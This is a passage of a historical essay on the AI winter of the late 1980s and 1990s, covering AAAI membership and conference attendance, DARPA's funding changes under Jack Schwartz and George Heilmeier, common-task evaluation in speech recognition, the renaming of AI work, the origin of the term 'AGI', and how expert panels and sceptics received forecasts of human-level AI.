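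AAAI's members were slower to leave, and it still had about 13,000 worldwide in late 1990, three years after the Lisp machine market collapsed. In 1980 it had run a single conference for 1,000 people, according to AAAI (1991). Its council heard in 1993 that membership had been falling for two years. Membership income in 1992 was $446,000, equivalent to about 11,000 people paying the standard $40 fee, though students paid half and members abroad paid extra. This income held up partly because the fee had risen from $25 in 1987.

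AAAI itself was never in financial danger. It had invested its profits from the boom, and its reserves grew from $4.4 million at the end of 1987 to $7 million at the end of 1992. Without investment returns it would have lost about $230,000 in 1992, but grants and scholarships it awarded accounted for most of that sum.

### Who stopped coming to conferences

According to Haigh, combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, fell sharply, reached its lowest point around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. This suggests a much longer winter than DARPA's budget does.

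The peak year is uncertain because the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), one of the two big general meetings, took place only in odd-numbered years at the time, so any total for 1986 depends on how one fills the gap. AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019), part of a Stanford University project that compiles statistics on the field, uses the average of the meetings before and after. The previous year's report, AI Index (2018), warns that some organisers could supply only estimates. It also notes that organisers often book venues more than a year ahead, so attendance may reflect venue size as much as demand.

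A bigger problem is that it is unclear what attendance measured. AAAI's 1988 conference still had 5,588 paying participants. According to AAAI's breakdown of their occupations, 14 percent were research scientists and another 8 percent were deans, professors or teachers. Managers, engineers, programmers, systems analysts, project leaders and consultants together made up just over half, so paid attendance could have halved without the loss of a single professor or research scientist. A further 1,731 people staffed the stands of 96 vendors.

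Attendance figures for the old general meetings also understate the field's recovery, because they leave out people who had moved to other conferences. In 2019, in the middle of another boom, IJCAI attracted 3,015 people, while about 13,500 that year attended NeurIPS, a conference on neural networks and machine learning that had begun in 1987. IJCAI's 2019 attendance was little more than half the number who paid to attend AAAI's conference in 1988.

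### Loss of standing

Word counts in books show an even longer decline. Haigh used Google's Ngram Viewer, which charts how often a phrase appears in a large collection of English texts. Use of "artificial intelligence" surged in the 1980s along with "expert systems", which was just as common by the end of the decade. Use of both terms then fell steeply, with "expert systems" falling faster. By 2010 writers were using "artificial intelligence" less than a third as often as they had at the peak, and its use was still falling.

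These counts are good evidence that the name had lost its appeal, but they measure activity poorly because some researchers and companies carried on under other names. Conference attendance had almost fully recovered by 2010, when use of the phrase was still falling. Haigh also cautions that the decline may not reflect what happened outside the United States and Britain.

Other computer scientists seem to have lost interest too. AI researchers had dominated the first ten years of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Feigenbaum and Raj Reddy, a speech recognition researcher, received it in 1994, and Haigh counts no further award for AI until 2011. That count excludes Leslie Valiant's 2010 award, which was partly for a mathematical theory of machine learning. The theory was a contribution to theoretical computer science, and few people would have called it AI at the time.

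The gap in awards doesn't show what researchers were achieving at the time, because awards come many years after the work. Feigenbaum and Reddy received theirs during the winter for work they had mostly done before it. Judea Pearl's award in 2011, which ended the gap, was for Bayesian networks, a method for reasoning under uncertainty that links beliefs to observations and revises their probabilities as new data arrive. He had set out the method in a book in 1988, just as the winter was beginning, so the committees of the 1990s could have honoured it but did not.

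The loss of standing worried the field's leaders. Barbara Grosz, AAAI's president from 1993 to 1995, recalled in *Whither AI* (2005) that the euphoria of the boom had gone, some of its expectations had not come true, and people were still concerned about an AI winter. Her main task was to help researchers agree on a plan for AI that included realistic predictions of what it could contribute over the next ten years. In 1993 AAAI's council was considering how to explain the field to government officials in Washington.

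### Research and teaching

Academic publishing grew through the first years of the slump. *Artificial intelligence in perspective* (Bobrow, 1993) notes that the journal *Artificial Intelligence* printed one volume of 300 pages in 1970 and six volumes totalling almost 2,400 pages in 1991. Journals publish slowly, so some of the 1991 papers must have described work done and funded before the cuts. The figures also end before the mid-1990s.

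AI became a more important part of computer science degrees at the same time. Haigh traces this through the ACM's model curricula. In 1968 AI was an advanced option whose description implied that it consisted mostly of examples. In 1991 the ACM and a partner society recommended AI and robotics as one of ten subjects for all students, with nine hours of lectures, the same as databases. Universities did not have to follow this advice, and the committees may have been catching up with the enthusiasm of the 1980s. But Haigh found no sign that AI courses disappeared or that established AI professors left for other areas in large numbers.

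Younger researchers had a harder time, although AAAI's minutes are ambiguous on this point. In 1990 the society received far fewer requests to fund workshops than in previous years, but many more applications for travel grants, and it raised the total budget for those grants from $25,000 to $40,000. The increase in applications could mean that more students were entering the field, or that supervisors could no longer afford to send their students to conferences.

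Research that 1980s textbooks had left out also grew. IBM's speech recognition group had replaced hand-written grammar with statistics from large collections of text, and by about 1992 this approach had become standard in language processing. Researchers at Bell Labs trained neural networks to read handwritten digits, and in 1996 the technology went into commercial machines for reading cheques. By the end of the 1990s, people could dictate to an ordinary home computer. Even Schwartz, who cut DARPA's funding for expert systems, started programmes in neural modelling and machine learning.

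Haigh argues that the loss of faith in the old methods made room for this variety. That is plausible, but the new work did not immediately make up for the cuts. Neural networks remained marginal until the 2010s, despite a burst of interest in the 1990s, and a researcher who lost a grant for expert systems could not simply switch to them.

The word "winter" fits the AI business and the field's reputation, which took longer to recover than its DARPA budgets. It is misleading when applied to research, which lost money and students in some places but did not stop. People who cite the winter as a time when AI stopped advancing mistake the loss of customers and prestige for a lack of results.

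One objection is that the results came from outside AI. The historian Aaron Mendon-Plasek, whom Haigh cites, argues that people working on pattern recognition had been a largely separate community since the 1950s, often in engineering schools. On this view, the success of neural networks in the 1990s came from a rival field, and AI as its members understood it did stagnate. This distinction matters for a history of the profession but much less for forecasts of what machines will be able to do, because a prediction that computers will read handwriting is correct regardless of which field achieves it.

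## How funders and researchers changed their practice

Research continued through the slump, but researchers had to justify it in new ways. Most federal money for AI in the United States had come from DARPA and other parts of the Department of Defense, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). A new head of DARPA's computing office could therefore change what researchers across the field had to prove.

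### Jack Schwartz's swimmers and surfers

Jacob (Jack) Schwartz, who took over that office in late 1987, considered AI promising in theory but far from ready, according to Roland and Shiman, the historians of Strategic Computing. He thought that computers were still too slow and that methods that worked on small problems failed on large ones. More money would not help much, in his view, because the field mainly needed new ideas. He compared the situation to trying to row to the moon, which people can reach, but not by putting more oarsmen in the boat.

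Schwartz also thought that a small agency should spend its money like a surfer, who waits for a good wave and rides it, rather than like a swimmer, who chooses a destination and struggles towards it whatever the currents. In his view, DARPA had been swimming towards machine intelligence. An IBM official had told him that the company spent a billion dollars a year just to keep up with Japanese mainframe computers. DARPA had far too little money to force a technology forward, but it could speed up one that was already advancing. In the late 1980s, Schwartz thought, that technology was parallel computing.

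The weakness of Schwartz's "surfing" strategy was that someone else had to pay for the early work that makes rapid progress possible. He partly made up for this with small programmes in neural modelling and machine learning, but most of DARPA's expert system contractors could expect little more funding from him.

He had explained his technical doubts in a 1987 encyclopedia article. He wrote that AI had yet to demonstrate any "unifying principles of self organization". Expert systems worked because programmers cleverly tailored each one to a narrow problem. He concluded that AI might need many separate systems, each imitating one kind of reasoning. This described the field well for about the next thirty years, but it no longer does, since a single language model can now write software, prove theorems and translate.

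John McCarthy replied in *Notes on Jack Schwartz's Limits of Artificial Intelligence* (1987). He took Schwartz to mean that researchers should pick sharply defined mathematical problems out of AI's confused goals and solve them. The ideal problem would be like nim, a simple game with a known winning strategy. McCarthy thought that too few of the mechanisms of intelligence were like nim, and gave chess as the obvious counterexample. He turned out to be right about chess, since Deep Blue beat Kasparov without anyone having solved the game mathematically.

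### The site visits and Raj Reddy's reply

Schwartz toured DARPA's contractors and made them defend their funding. Before he visited Carnegie Mellon, he asked its researchers to show what they had achieved in three years of Strategic Computing. They prepared figures on their progress in speech recognition, autonomous driving and language processing, which Allen Newell and Raj Reddy presented in a half-hour briefing. Schwartz told them he saw no improvement and, when they asked what he meant, said he "didn't see any new ideas". One of the researchers concluded that Schwartz would have judged them a failure whatever they did.

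On the West Coast, Schwartz sat at one end of a large hotel dining hall and had each project leader stand alone at the other end for fifteen minutes or less. Richard Fikes of IntelliCorp, which was building expert system tools for DARPA, called it "Kafkaesque".

Most of this testimony comes from people who lost funding or expected to. Edward Feigenbaum, however, thought Schwartz had treated him fairly. Schwartz's decisions were less harsh than his manner. He gave Carnegie Mellon a poor evaluation but then increased the budgets for speech recognition and for the university's robot van. The visits suggest that he wanted both measurable progress and new ideas, and these can conflict. Measurable progress often comes from refining an old idea, so a group could meet its targets every year and still have no new ideas to show him.

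In November 1987 the two DARPA managers responsible for AI, Allen Sears and Robert Simpson, phoned Reddy, then president of AAAI, and asked for help. The agency's front office wanted to know what the field had accomplished and how anyone could measure its progress. It also asked which breakthroughs might come in the next ten years, how much they would cost, and how to get promising results into industry quickly.

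*Foundations and Grand Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (Reddy, 1988), a presidential address to AAAI, described recent advances and the theoretical insights that had come from thirty years of "stable, sustained, systematic explorations". Funding had been less stable than this suggests, since the field lost its DARPA speech funding in the 1970s and was losing funding again when Reddy spoke. He also proposed a set of grand challenges for the future, including a world champion chess machine, a telephone that translates between callers, a car that avoids accidents, and systems that can replicate themselves.

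An outsider could tell whether anyone had reached these goals, but the goals had no reliable schedule. Three decades later, Mani reviewed them in *Artificial Intelligence's Grand Challenges* and found that researchers had achieved some quickly, such as the chess machine, while others, such as self-replicating systems, still needed breakthroughs.

Simpson answered the same questions inside DARPA. He compiled a list of more than eighty AI systems in operation or in prototype, and said that the price of one B-1 or B-2 bomber would pay for a decade of AI research. Schwartz was unmoved, but the arguments persuaded his superior, Craig Fields, to restore much of the money for basic AI research in the 1991 budget. The list is weak evidence of usefulness because it mixes prototypes with working systems.

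The 1988 issue of *AI Magazine* that contained Reddy's address (Vol. 9, No. 4) also had an article on how evaluation guides AI research and another on how to evaluate candidates for expert systems. AI researchers were therefore discussing how to judge their work, as well as defending it to DARPA.

### George Heilmeier's questions

DARPA had examined AI research in a similar way a decade earlier. George Heilmeier, an electrical engineer who became the agency's director in 1975, asked six questions about every proposal. He asked what the limits of current practice were, what state the technology was in, what was new about the idea, how to measure success, what the milestones and "mid-term exams" would be, and how he would know that the researchers were making progress.

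The reasons for this were mostly political. In 1970 Congress had passed the Mansfield amendment, which barred the Defense Department from funding basic research with no direct military use. Congress repealed it a year later, but the department kept many of the policies it had adopted to comply. In 1972 Congress added the word "Defense" to ARPA's name as a reminder of its mission. The Vietnam War and the Watergate scandal had made politicians suspicious of the military and of government spending.

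AI researchers were not used to such questions. A delegation told Heilmeier, as he remembered it, that his job was to get money to good people and not ask questions. He said they wanted "a cashier's booth set up in the Pentagon". In the early 1970s, the computing office spent about 60 percent of its money on basic research and 40 percent on applied research. Under Heilmeier, the proportions roughly reversed. He also drastically cut funding for speech recognition, which had missed its benchmarks.

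His successor was friendlier to AI, and the computing office began rebuilding its research budget in 1979. Schwartz and the front office therefore revived a practice that had lapsed during the boom. The history of speech recognition shows one danger of this practice. In 1978 and 1979, soon after the cuts, researchers at Carnegie Mellon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that computers could analyse the sounds of speech much more easily than people had believed. Researchers who miss a milestone have probably promised too much, but they may still be close to their next useful discovery.

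### Common-task evaluation in speech recognition

DARPA returned to speech recognition in the 1980s with a better way to answer Heilmeier's questions. In common-task evaluation, every research group attempts the same task with the same data, and the sponsor publishes the scores. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) lists its main parts as public training data, a set of enrolled competitors and a referee who does the scoring. For speech recognition, it works like this:

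1. The organisers record many people speaking and write down exactly what they said. In TIMIT, an influential early collection that DARPA funded, 630 Americans read ten sentences each.
2. They give all the groups one part of the recordings, with transcripts, and the groups use it to develop and train their programs.
3. They hold back the rest for the test. Otherwise a program could do well by memorising the recordings, and nobody would know how it would cope with new speech.
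4. Each group runs its program on the test recordings and sends the output to the referee.
5. The referee counts everyone's errors in the same way and publishes the results.

The usual score is the word error rate. The referee adds up the words a program got wrong, left out or inserted, then divides the total by the number of words the person said. Suppose someone says "show me all ships in the Pacific" and the program produces "show me ships in the specific ocean". It has left out "all", replaced "Pacific" with "specific" and inserted "ocean", which makes three errors in seven words, a rate of 43 percent.

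Roland and Shiman link Schwartz's extra funding for speech recognition to the field's progress in creating standard tests. The technology was also improving. In January 1986 Carnegie Mellon had demonstrated a system that recognised 250 words in continuous speech from any speaker, and by 1987 it could handle 1,000 words with 95 percent accuracy. An official could use figures like these to follow progress without relying on the researchers' opinion of their own work, which was difficult to do with a general-purpose expert system or a one-off demonstration.

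In *Emerging trends*, Church (2017) credits the idea to Charles Wayne, who restarted American funding for speech and language research in the mid-1980s. Church, who worked in the field, argues that no other sort of programme could have won funding at the time. This can't be true of AI in general, since DARPA was then spending heavily on expert systems and an autonomous vehicle without such tests. It is more plausible for speech recognition, which had already lost DARPA's support once.

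The method rewarded steady improvement. *More than Marketing?* (2024) describes how frequent testing allowed "hill climbing", where researchers make a small change, keep it if the score improves, and try another. Shared data and clear goals also made it easier for new groups to enter the field.

It suited statistical programs particularly well. "Right" and "write" sound the same, for example, so a program can't choose between them by sound alone. But in a large collection of text, it will count "turn right" many times and "turn write" almost never. More text gives it better counts and usually fewer errors, whereas a program based on hand-written rules improves only when somebody writes a better rule.

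Shared tests lead researchers to neglect whatever the score leaves out. Word error rate counts a missing "not" the same as a missing "the", although only the missing "not" would reverse the meaning of an order. Shared tests can also discourage unfamiliar methods, which often do worse at first. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) quotes the researchers Koch and Peterson, who argue that when high-status publication depends on having the best score, the safest choice is "incrementally advancing proven methods". Their evidence mostly concerns the 2010s, when neural networks crowded out several other approaches. In 1980s speech recognition, shared tests had the opposite effect, helping statistical methods, then outside the mainstream, compete with the established rule-based ones.

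Work on combining abilities also suffered. Brachman, Gunning and Burke (2020) write in *DARPA's Impact on AI* that for several decades after Strategic Computing, researchers worked more separately on problems such as vision, speech and planning. They think general intelligence depends on integrating these abilities, and that researchers seldom attempt this unless a sponsor pushes them. They wrote partly from experience inside DARPA, so they may exaggerate its importance. But the agency did later find a way to apply a shared test to complete systems, with a 2004 race for driverless vehicles over more than 130 miles of desert trails. No vehicle lasted half an hour that year, but five finished the race in 2005.

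Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that modern deep learning still puts reliable performance ahead of clear concepts and scientific understanding. Measuring performance has made claims about particular tasks much easier to check than they were in 1983. But funders could not tell from a low word error rate how far away human-level AI was.

### New names for AI

Researchers also changed how they described their work. *A brief history of AI* (2021) states that the AI winter was so harsh that researchers tended to avoid the term "AI" and used titles such as "informatics" or "analytics" instead. The claim is broad and was made long afterwards, but some evidence with specific dates supports it.

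The man at the 1984 panel whose company group was trying to drop the term "artificial intelligence" was an early example. DARPA's 1989 draft plan for a second phase of Strategic Computing moved "machine intelligence", which had its own level in the original programme's diagram, under "software". In 1994 AAAI prepared a report for DARPA on "twenty-first century intelligent systems", but this is weaker evidence of a move away from the term because AAAI kept "artificial intelligence" in its own name.

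The stigma lasted into the 2000s. *AI winter*, the archived Wikipedia article, quotes a 2005 New York Times report that some computer scientists and software engineers avoided the term "artificial intelligence" at the field's low point for fear of looking like "wild-eyed dreamers". It also quotes a 2007 Economist article about investors who disliked the term "voice recognition" because, like "artificial intelligence", it reminded them of systems that had failed to live up to their promises. Speech recognition had produced good results on DARPA's tests, but these evidently had not improved its reputation with investors.

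Senator lists "decision support" and "optimization" among the terms that people use in research proposals during AI winters. According to Haigh, the idea behind expert systems reappeared in business in the 1990s as "business logic".

"Machine learning" is a different case, because the name already belonged to a separate group of researchers. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) traces this group to a workshop in 1981, when expert systems were becoming fashionable. Haigh adds that IBM's speech researchers did not regard their work as AI even in the 1970s, although ARPA classed its own speech programme as AI. So when neural networks revived as "machine learning", some researchers may have been avoiding the discredited "AI" label, but others had never used it.

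Researchers also had intellectual reasons for dropping the name "AI". Doyle (1988), in *Big Problems for Artificial Intelligence*, compared AI's main problems with those of neighbouring fields and found that few were unique to AI. A researcher whose problem also belonged to statistics or linguistics could easily relabel the work without changing it.

Conference paper titles are a small test of how quickly the old terms disappeared. In 1989 a conference called Innovative Applications of AI began alongside AAAI's main research meeting and accepted only systems already in use. Senator counted the papers with "expert" or "knowledge" in their titles each year, and the table groups those counts.

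| Years | Papers | "Expert" in title | "Knowledge" in title |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989–1991 | 73 | 21 (29%) | 13 (18%) |
| 1992–1993 | 35 | 6 (17%) | 13 (37%) |
| 1994–1996 | 51 | 10 (20%) | 4 (8%) |

Cutter's newsletter predicted in 1990 that the term "knowledge-based systems" would soon replace "expert systems". For a couple of years the paper titles seemed to follow that prediction, but then "knowledge" became the rarer word. The numbers are small, and people who had abandoned the AI label were unlikely to submit papers to an AI conference. Still, a fifth of the papers in the mid-1990s had "expert" in the title, so some people who built working systems still called them expert systems, although the term had disappeared from titles at AAAI's main research conference.

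The new meeting, which at first accepted only deployed systems, owed at least as much to the boom as to the bust. AAAI had already split its main conference into science and engineering tracks in 1986, at the height of the boom, and by 1989 companies had enough working systems to fill a conference. The deployment rule still looks partly like a response to broken promises, because it excluded prototypes that might never work outside a laboratory. In 1997 the meeting began to accept systems that nobody had deployed yet.

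### Which changes came from the bust?

Schwartz's cuts to expert systems are most clearly connected to the bust. Roland and Shiman link the mood at DARPA to the collapse of the Lisp machine market and to start-ups' failure to produce what investors expected. Schwartz also had theoretical objections and might have cut the programme anyway, but commercial failure made it harder for anyone to argue with him. The bust is also the most likely reason companies avoided the name "AI".

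Common-task evaluation predates the bust, although it can look like a consequence because DARPA adopted it in the late 1980s in place of grand claims about general intelligence, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025). The same work notes that Bill Highleyman outlined many of the principles in a 1959 doctoral thesis on recognising handwritten characters. Wayne's programme also began in the mid-1980s, when expert systems were still booming.

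Wayne was responding to an earlier critic, John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, who had chaired the ALPAC panel on machine translation. In his 1969 letter "Whither Speech Recognition?", Pierce extended his criticism to speech research. He thought that glamour was attracting money to the field and that researchers were fooling themselves with theories instead of looking at how well their machines performed. Church blames Pierce's attacks for the funding drought before Wayne. They are only part of the explanation, because DARPA began a large speech programme in 1971, after both the ALPAC report and the letter had appeared, and withdrew its support only when the programme disappointed Heilmeier.

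The statistical methods that did well in these tests were older too. Hidden Markov models, which work out the most probable sequence of words behind a series of sounds, came from government research on codes in the 1960s, according to Speech Technology's *What's New in Government-sponsored Speech Recognition Research*. IBM applied them to speech in the 1970s, training its programs partly on 100 million words of legal documents it had digitized while defending itself in antitrust cases. By 1984 its system could reliably transcribe speech with a 5,000-word vocabulary, but a mainframe had to run overnight to process each sentence. These methods spread as computers became cheaper, and they would probably have spread without a slump.

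Data-driven methods did not take over at once. Church (2011) recalls in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* that when researchers started a small workshop on large text collections in 1993, "all we wanted was a seat at the table". Church and Liberman (2021) describe the change in *The Future of Computational Linguistics* as a revival of the data-driven approach of the 1950s, after a period when people treated AI as applied logic.

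Some of the pressure for quick results came from defence politics. In 1986 a presidential panel, the Packard Commission, recommended that DARPA build more prototypes of products for the armed services. This pressure affected the Pilot's Associate, Strategic Computing's assistant for fighter pilots. In a cockpit simulation in March 1988, Lockheed's version dealt with a stuck fuel valve, replanned the mission and advised on evasive action, although it needed 180 minutes of computing for a 30-minute flight. Soon afterwards, DARPA ordered the project to concentrate on low-risk development with existing computers. Carl Lizza, an Air Force scientist who worked on it, said the project no longer had the freedom to "explore, create, postulate, and fail".

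The Good Science Project, which has studied DARPA's work with the armed services, says instead that the Air Force was so pleased with the demonstration that it chose to start preparing the system for real aircraft. In both accounts, the project was doing well when it came under pressure, so disappointment with AI is a poor explanation for the pressure.

The end of the Cold War came too late to cause the changes of 1987 and 1988. It had more influence afterwards, when DARPA began to emphasise technologies with both civilian and military uses, and economic competition with Japan became a stronger argument than the Soviet threat. The plan for a second phase of Strategic Computing dropped most of the original plan's military language. But DARPA was not simply becoming a civilian agency, since Fields was also asking the armed services at the time for more written commitments to help pay for projects.

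The bust helped spread the new standards of proof, though it did not create them. When DARPA had to choose which AI projects to protect, speech recognition already had published scores and most expert system projects did not. This gave other researchers a good reason to publish scores too.

Funders and researchers were slow to change their practice. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) quotes senior language researchers who described an earlier period of "patient money", when DARPA required no deliverables and groups showed off their work with toy demonstrations. Many of them dated the rise of benchmarks to the late 1990s and early 2000s, long after the Lisp machine market collapsed. Some attributed this rise to the arrival of methods from statistics and machine learning. Others thought the community had grown too large for people to keep track of progress through personal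 contacts. One credited Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001, and summed up his attitude as "show me the metrics".

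## How forecasts of human-level AI were received from the 1990s to 2022

Researchers who had to show their sponsors good scores had little reason to talk about human-level AI, and young researchers had cause to avoid the subject. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) recalls being advised, as a new PhD in 1990, to leave the term "artificial intelligence" out of job applications. A year later Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, complained that "nobody talks about replicating the full gamut of human intelligence any more" (quoted by Haigh in *Communications of the ACM*). Brooks thought the field had retreated into specialised subproblems.

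In *Eye on the Prize* (1995), published in AAAI's magazine, Nilsson argued that AI was about to return to programs with general, humanlike competence, which would use specialised programs as tools, much as people do. Nilsson was a senior figure with a secure reputation, and the article called for a change of direction but gave no date. For about fifteen years after the bust, most people who gave dates worked outside the main AI conferences.

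### Where the forecasts went

In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, told a NASA-sponsored symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the "singularity" because he thought nobody could predict what would follow it. Hans Moravec was still publishing forecasts based on computing power, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil used similar extrapolations in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which predicted human-level AI by 2029.

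These writers had readers but no professional society. Muehlhauser describes a tight-knit group of futurists who met in the 1990s on mailing lists such as Extropy Chat and SL4. They discussed the singularity and transhumanism, the idea that people should use technology to overcome human biological limits. The group produced 18 of the 65 individual forecasts in the collection Muehlhauser examined.

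The collapse of the expert system market gave forecasters of human-level AI little reason to change their minds. They had based their dates on the price of computing, which kept falling throughout the AI winter, and they had never expected hand-written rules to produce a mind. But an AI professor who came across these forecasts would often have found them next to plans for uploading brains into computers, which probably hurt their credibility. By the mid-2000s, skepticism about such forecasts had a ready audience. Kassan began *A.I. Gone Awry*, an article in *Skeptic* magazine, by complaining that computer scientists and futurists had been promising human-level AI "soon" for decades.

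### A separate name: artificial general intelligence

A few AI researchers still wanted to build general intelligence. In about 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on the subject, provisionally titled "Real AI". Goertzel thought that title too controversial and emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. Goertzel writes in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he learned only years later that Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in a 1997 article about future technology and its risks.

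Kurzweil preferred the term "strong AI". Goertzel disliked it because it implied that everyone else's AI was weak, and because philosophers already used it for a claim about whether machines can have minds. "General" had the advantage of recalling the *g* factor, the general intelligence that IQ tests are supposed to measure.

The new term was circulating before the book was published. *Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002), a chapter that Kurzweil's website posted in August 2002, already used the abbreviation "AGI", although the forthcoming book was still called *Real AI*. The hardback of *Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007) came out only in November 2006, according to the publisher's record.

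In the opening chapter of *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel wrote that work on AGI had "a bit of a bad reputation", as if it were like building a perpetual motion machine. They replied that well-established physical laws rule out perpetual motion, whereas no known law rules out AGI. They also thought the field had learned the wrong lesson from Japan's Fifth Generation project. Researchers had concluded that it was a mistake to try to build a complete intelligent system, but Pennachin and Goertzel thought the mistake was trying to build one without a theory of mind.

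This is direct testimony that a failure of the 1980s was still discouraging ambitious research twenty years later. However, Pennachin and Goertzel were promoting their own system and had an interest in blaming its reception on other people's prejudice. They also treated the Japanese project as an attempt at general intelligence, which fits what its planners told the public much better than the work its engineers did. If AI researchers did draw a lesson about general intelligence from the project, they drew it largely from the publicity.

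Wang and Goertzel, in their *Introduction* to a 2012 collection on the theory of AGI, traced the mainstream's wariness further back, to the failures of the Fifth Generation project and the General Problem Solver, which Newell and Simon had begun in the 1950s. They also reported the opposing view, from the standard AI textbook, that the retreat from grand projects had made the field more rigorous. Researchers had begun to build on existing theories and to support their claims with theorems or hard experimental evidence instead of intuition. On this view, people who wanted to go back to building thinking machines were asking the field to lower its standards.

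The AGI researchers set up their own institutions. Wang (2007) reports in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction since kept up to date, that about 40 people attended a first workshop in 2006, and that an annual conference followed in 2008 and a journal in 2009. Wang writes that human-level AI was by then "less taboo", though still far from popular. The separate name let AGI researchers discuss their goal openly, but it probably also made the goal easier for mainstream researchers to ignore, since they could now regard human-level AI as another group's subject.

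### Two panels of experts

In 2008 AAAI's president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, appointed a panel on the long-term future of AI, partly because of public interest in the singularity. AAAI told the panel to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures". Its members were leading AI researchers, including Barbara Grosz, who had led AAAI during the AI winter. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the dangers of genetic engineering.

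*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) is an interim report on the panel's findings. The panellists were enthusiastic about AI's future benefits in medicine, transport and education. But they were sceptical of a coming singularity, of a large-scale loss of human control over intelligent machines, and of an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers. They suggested explaining to the public that such outcomes were unlikely and that scientists were not worried about them.

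The interim report gave neither a probability for these outcomes nor an argument that they were unlikely. Some panellists wanted more research to define an intelligence explosion properly and understand how likely it was. That was sensible advice, but if the field still had to work out what an intelligence explosion was, the planned outreach to reassure people about it was premature.

Horvitz and Selman made little use of history. They contrasted AI with the biology of 1975, which had been moving so fast that researchers had agreed to a moratorium. They wrote that AI scientists openly called their own field's progress "somewhat disappointing" given earlier hopes, but they did not mention the AI winter, expert systems or the Fifth Generation project. Their confidence seems to have come mainly from what AI could do in 2009, which is how experts often judge the near future.

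In *Intelligence Explosion*, a later set of slides, Selman recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency. The warnings had come from outside AI, and the members had found them too alarmist. Five years later, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically. The main reason, according to Selman, was that machine perception was finally starting to work. In 2012, a neural network by Geoffrey Hinton and two students had easily won an image-recognition contest, beating programs that their designers had refined for years.

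The panel's 2009 discussions also led to Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which is meant to review AI at regular intervals for a century (Horvitz, 2014). For its first report, published in September 2016, a panel of 17 people led by Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin considered how AI might affect a typical North American city by 2030. They found no reason to think that AI was an imminent threat to humankind and thought it unlikely that anyone would soon develop machines with lasting goals and intentions of their own.

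This claim was narrower than the AAAI panel's because it covered only the near future. The 2016 panel wrote mostly about applications such as driving, health care and policing. That choice was reasonable for a report meant to help city governments and companies, but it left the most prominent academic study of AI's future with little discussion of the forecasts people were arguing about.

### Sceptics who pointed to past cycles

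As neural networks improved, companies began to advertise AI again, and critics responded by citing the history of failed predictions. Three critics used that history in different ways.

In 1991, Rodney Brooks complained that nobody talked about human-level intelligence, but by September 2017 he thought people talked about it far too much. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, he described "hysteria" about how powerful AI would become and how many jobs it would destroy. He wrote that people had overestimated AI in the 1960s and 1980s and were doing so again, but that they were probably underestimating its long-term prospects.

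Most of the essay did not depend on that history. Brooks argued, for example, that people misjudge machines by assuming that a machine that can do a task also has the related abilities a person would have. Someone who can tell you that a photograph shows people playing frisbee can also tell you roughly what shape a frisbee is and whether you can eat one. An image-labelling program in 2017 could write the caption but could not answer either question. The argument was correct about those programs, but the example is dated because current models can answer both.

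Brooks also thought that forecasters ignored how long it takes to put a technology to use. Some had predicted that robots would replace more than 90 percent of workers in jobs such as grounds maintenance. In the extract in Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they predict the future* (2017), Brooks replied that no robots were doing such work and that there had been no realistic demonstrations. In a later post, Brooks described slow adoption as a common pattern in all new technologies. This pattern is a good reason to expect a delay between an invention and its effects on employment, but it is much weaker evidence about when the invention will come.

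Elsewhere on his website, Brooks argued that human-level intelligence must be "a very hard goal", because researchers had pursued it for sixty years without coming close and were neither lazy nor stupid. Few people would disagree that the goal is hard, but we can't tell from sixty years of failure how much difficulty remains. Someone could have made the same argument about computer chess in 1996, after almost forty years of missed predictions and one year before Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

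Luciano Floridi, a philosopher then at Oxford, argued from the pattern of boom and bust itself. *AI and Its New Winter* (Floridi, 2020) begins, "The trouble with seasonal metaphors is that they are cyclical." Floridi continued that anyone who says AI has come through a winter should remember that winter will return. He described a winter almost as a healthy correction, in which investors become more discerning and journalists stop exaggerating. This argument is weak, because calling a slump a winter doesn't make another one inevitable. Real winters recur because the Earth goes round the Sun, and in his opening Floridi gives no comparable mechanism for AI beyond people's tendency to get carried away.

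Floridi's other argument against human-level AI, which is unrelated to cycles, is that AI separates successful action from intelligence. He makes it in *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*. A dishwasher cleans plates well without understanding anything, and more advanced machines differ only in how much they can do this way. Floridi concluded that talk of a singularity was distracting at best and irresponsible at worst. But even if he is right about the nature of AI, a machine that did most human work without any intelligence would still count as transformative AI. His argument is about what to call such a machine, and is no reason to doubt that someone will build one.

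Melanie Mitchell combined the history with the most developed technical case against such forecasts. She began with companies' failed promises of self-driving cars by 2020 and quoted Drew McDermott's 1984 worst-case scenario for the field. She described a repeating cycle in which apparent breakthroughs lead to bold predictions and investment, then progress stalls and funding disappears. She expected the cycle to continue and blamed it partly on four mistakes in how people think about intelligence.

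- **Treating narrow success as a step towards general intelligence.** This is the assumption that Hubert Dreyfus attacked in 1965 and later called the first-step fallacy. His brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the Moon.
- **Assuming that what is hard for people is hard for machines.** DeepMind's researchers called the board game Go one of the most challenging of domains. But a machine that beat the world's best Go players could not have begun to play charades, which requires acting, language and a sense of what other people are thinking.
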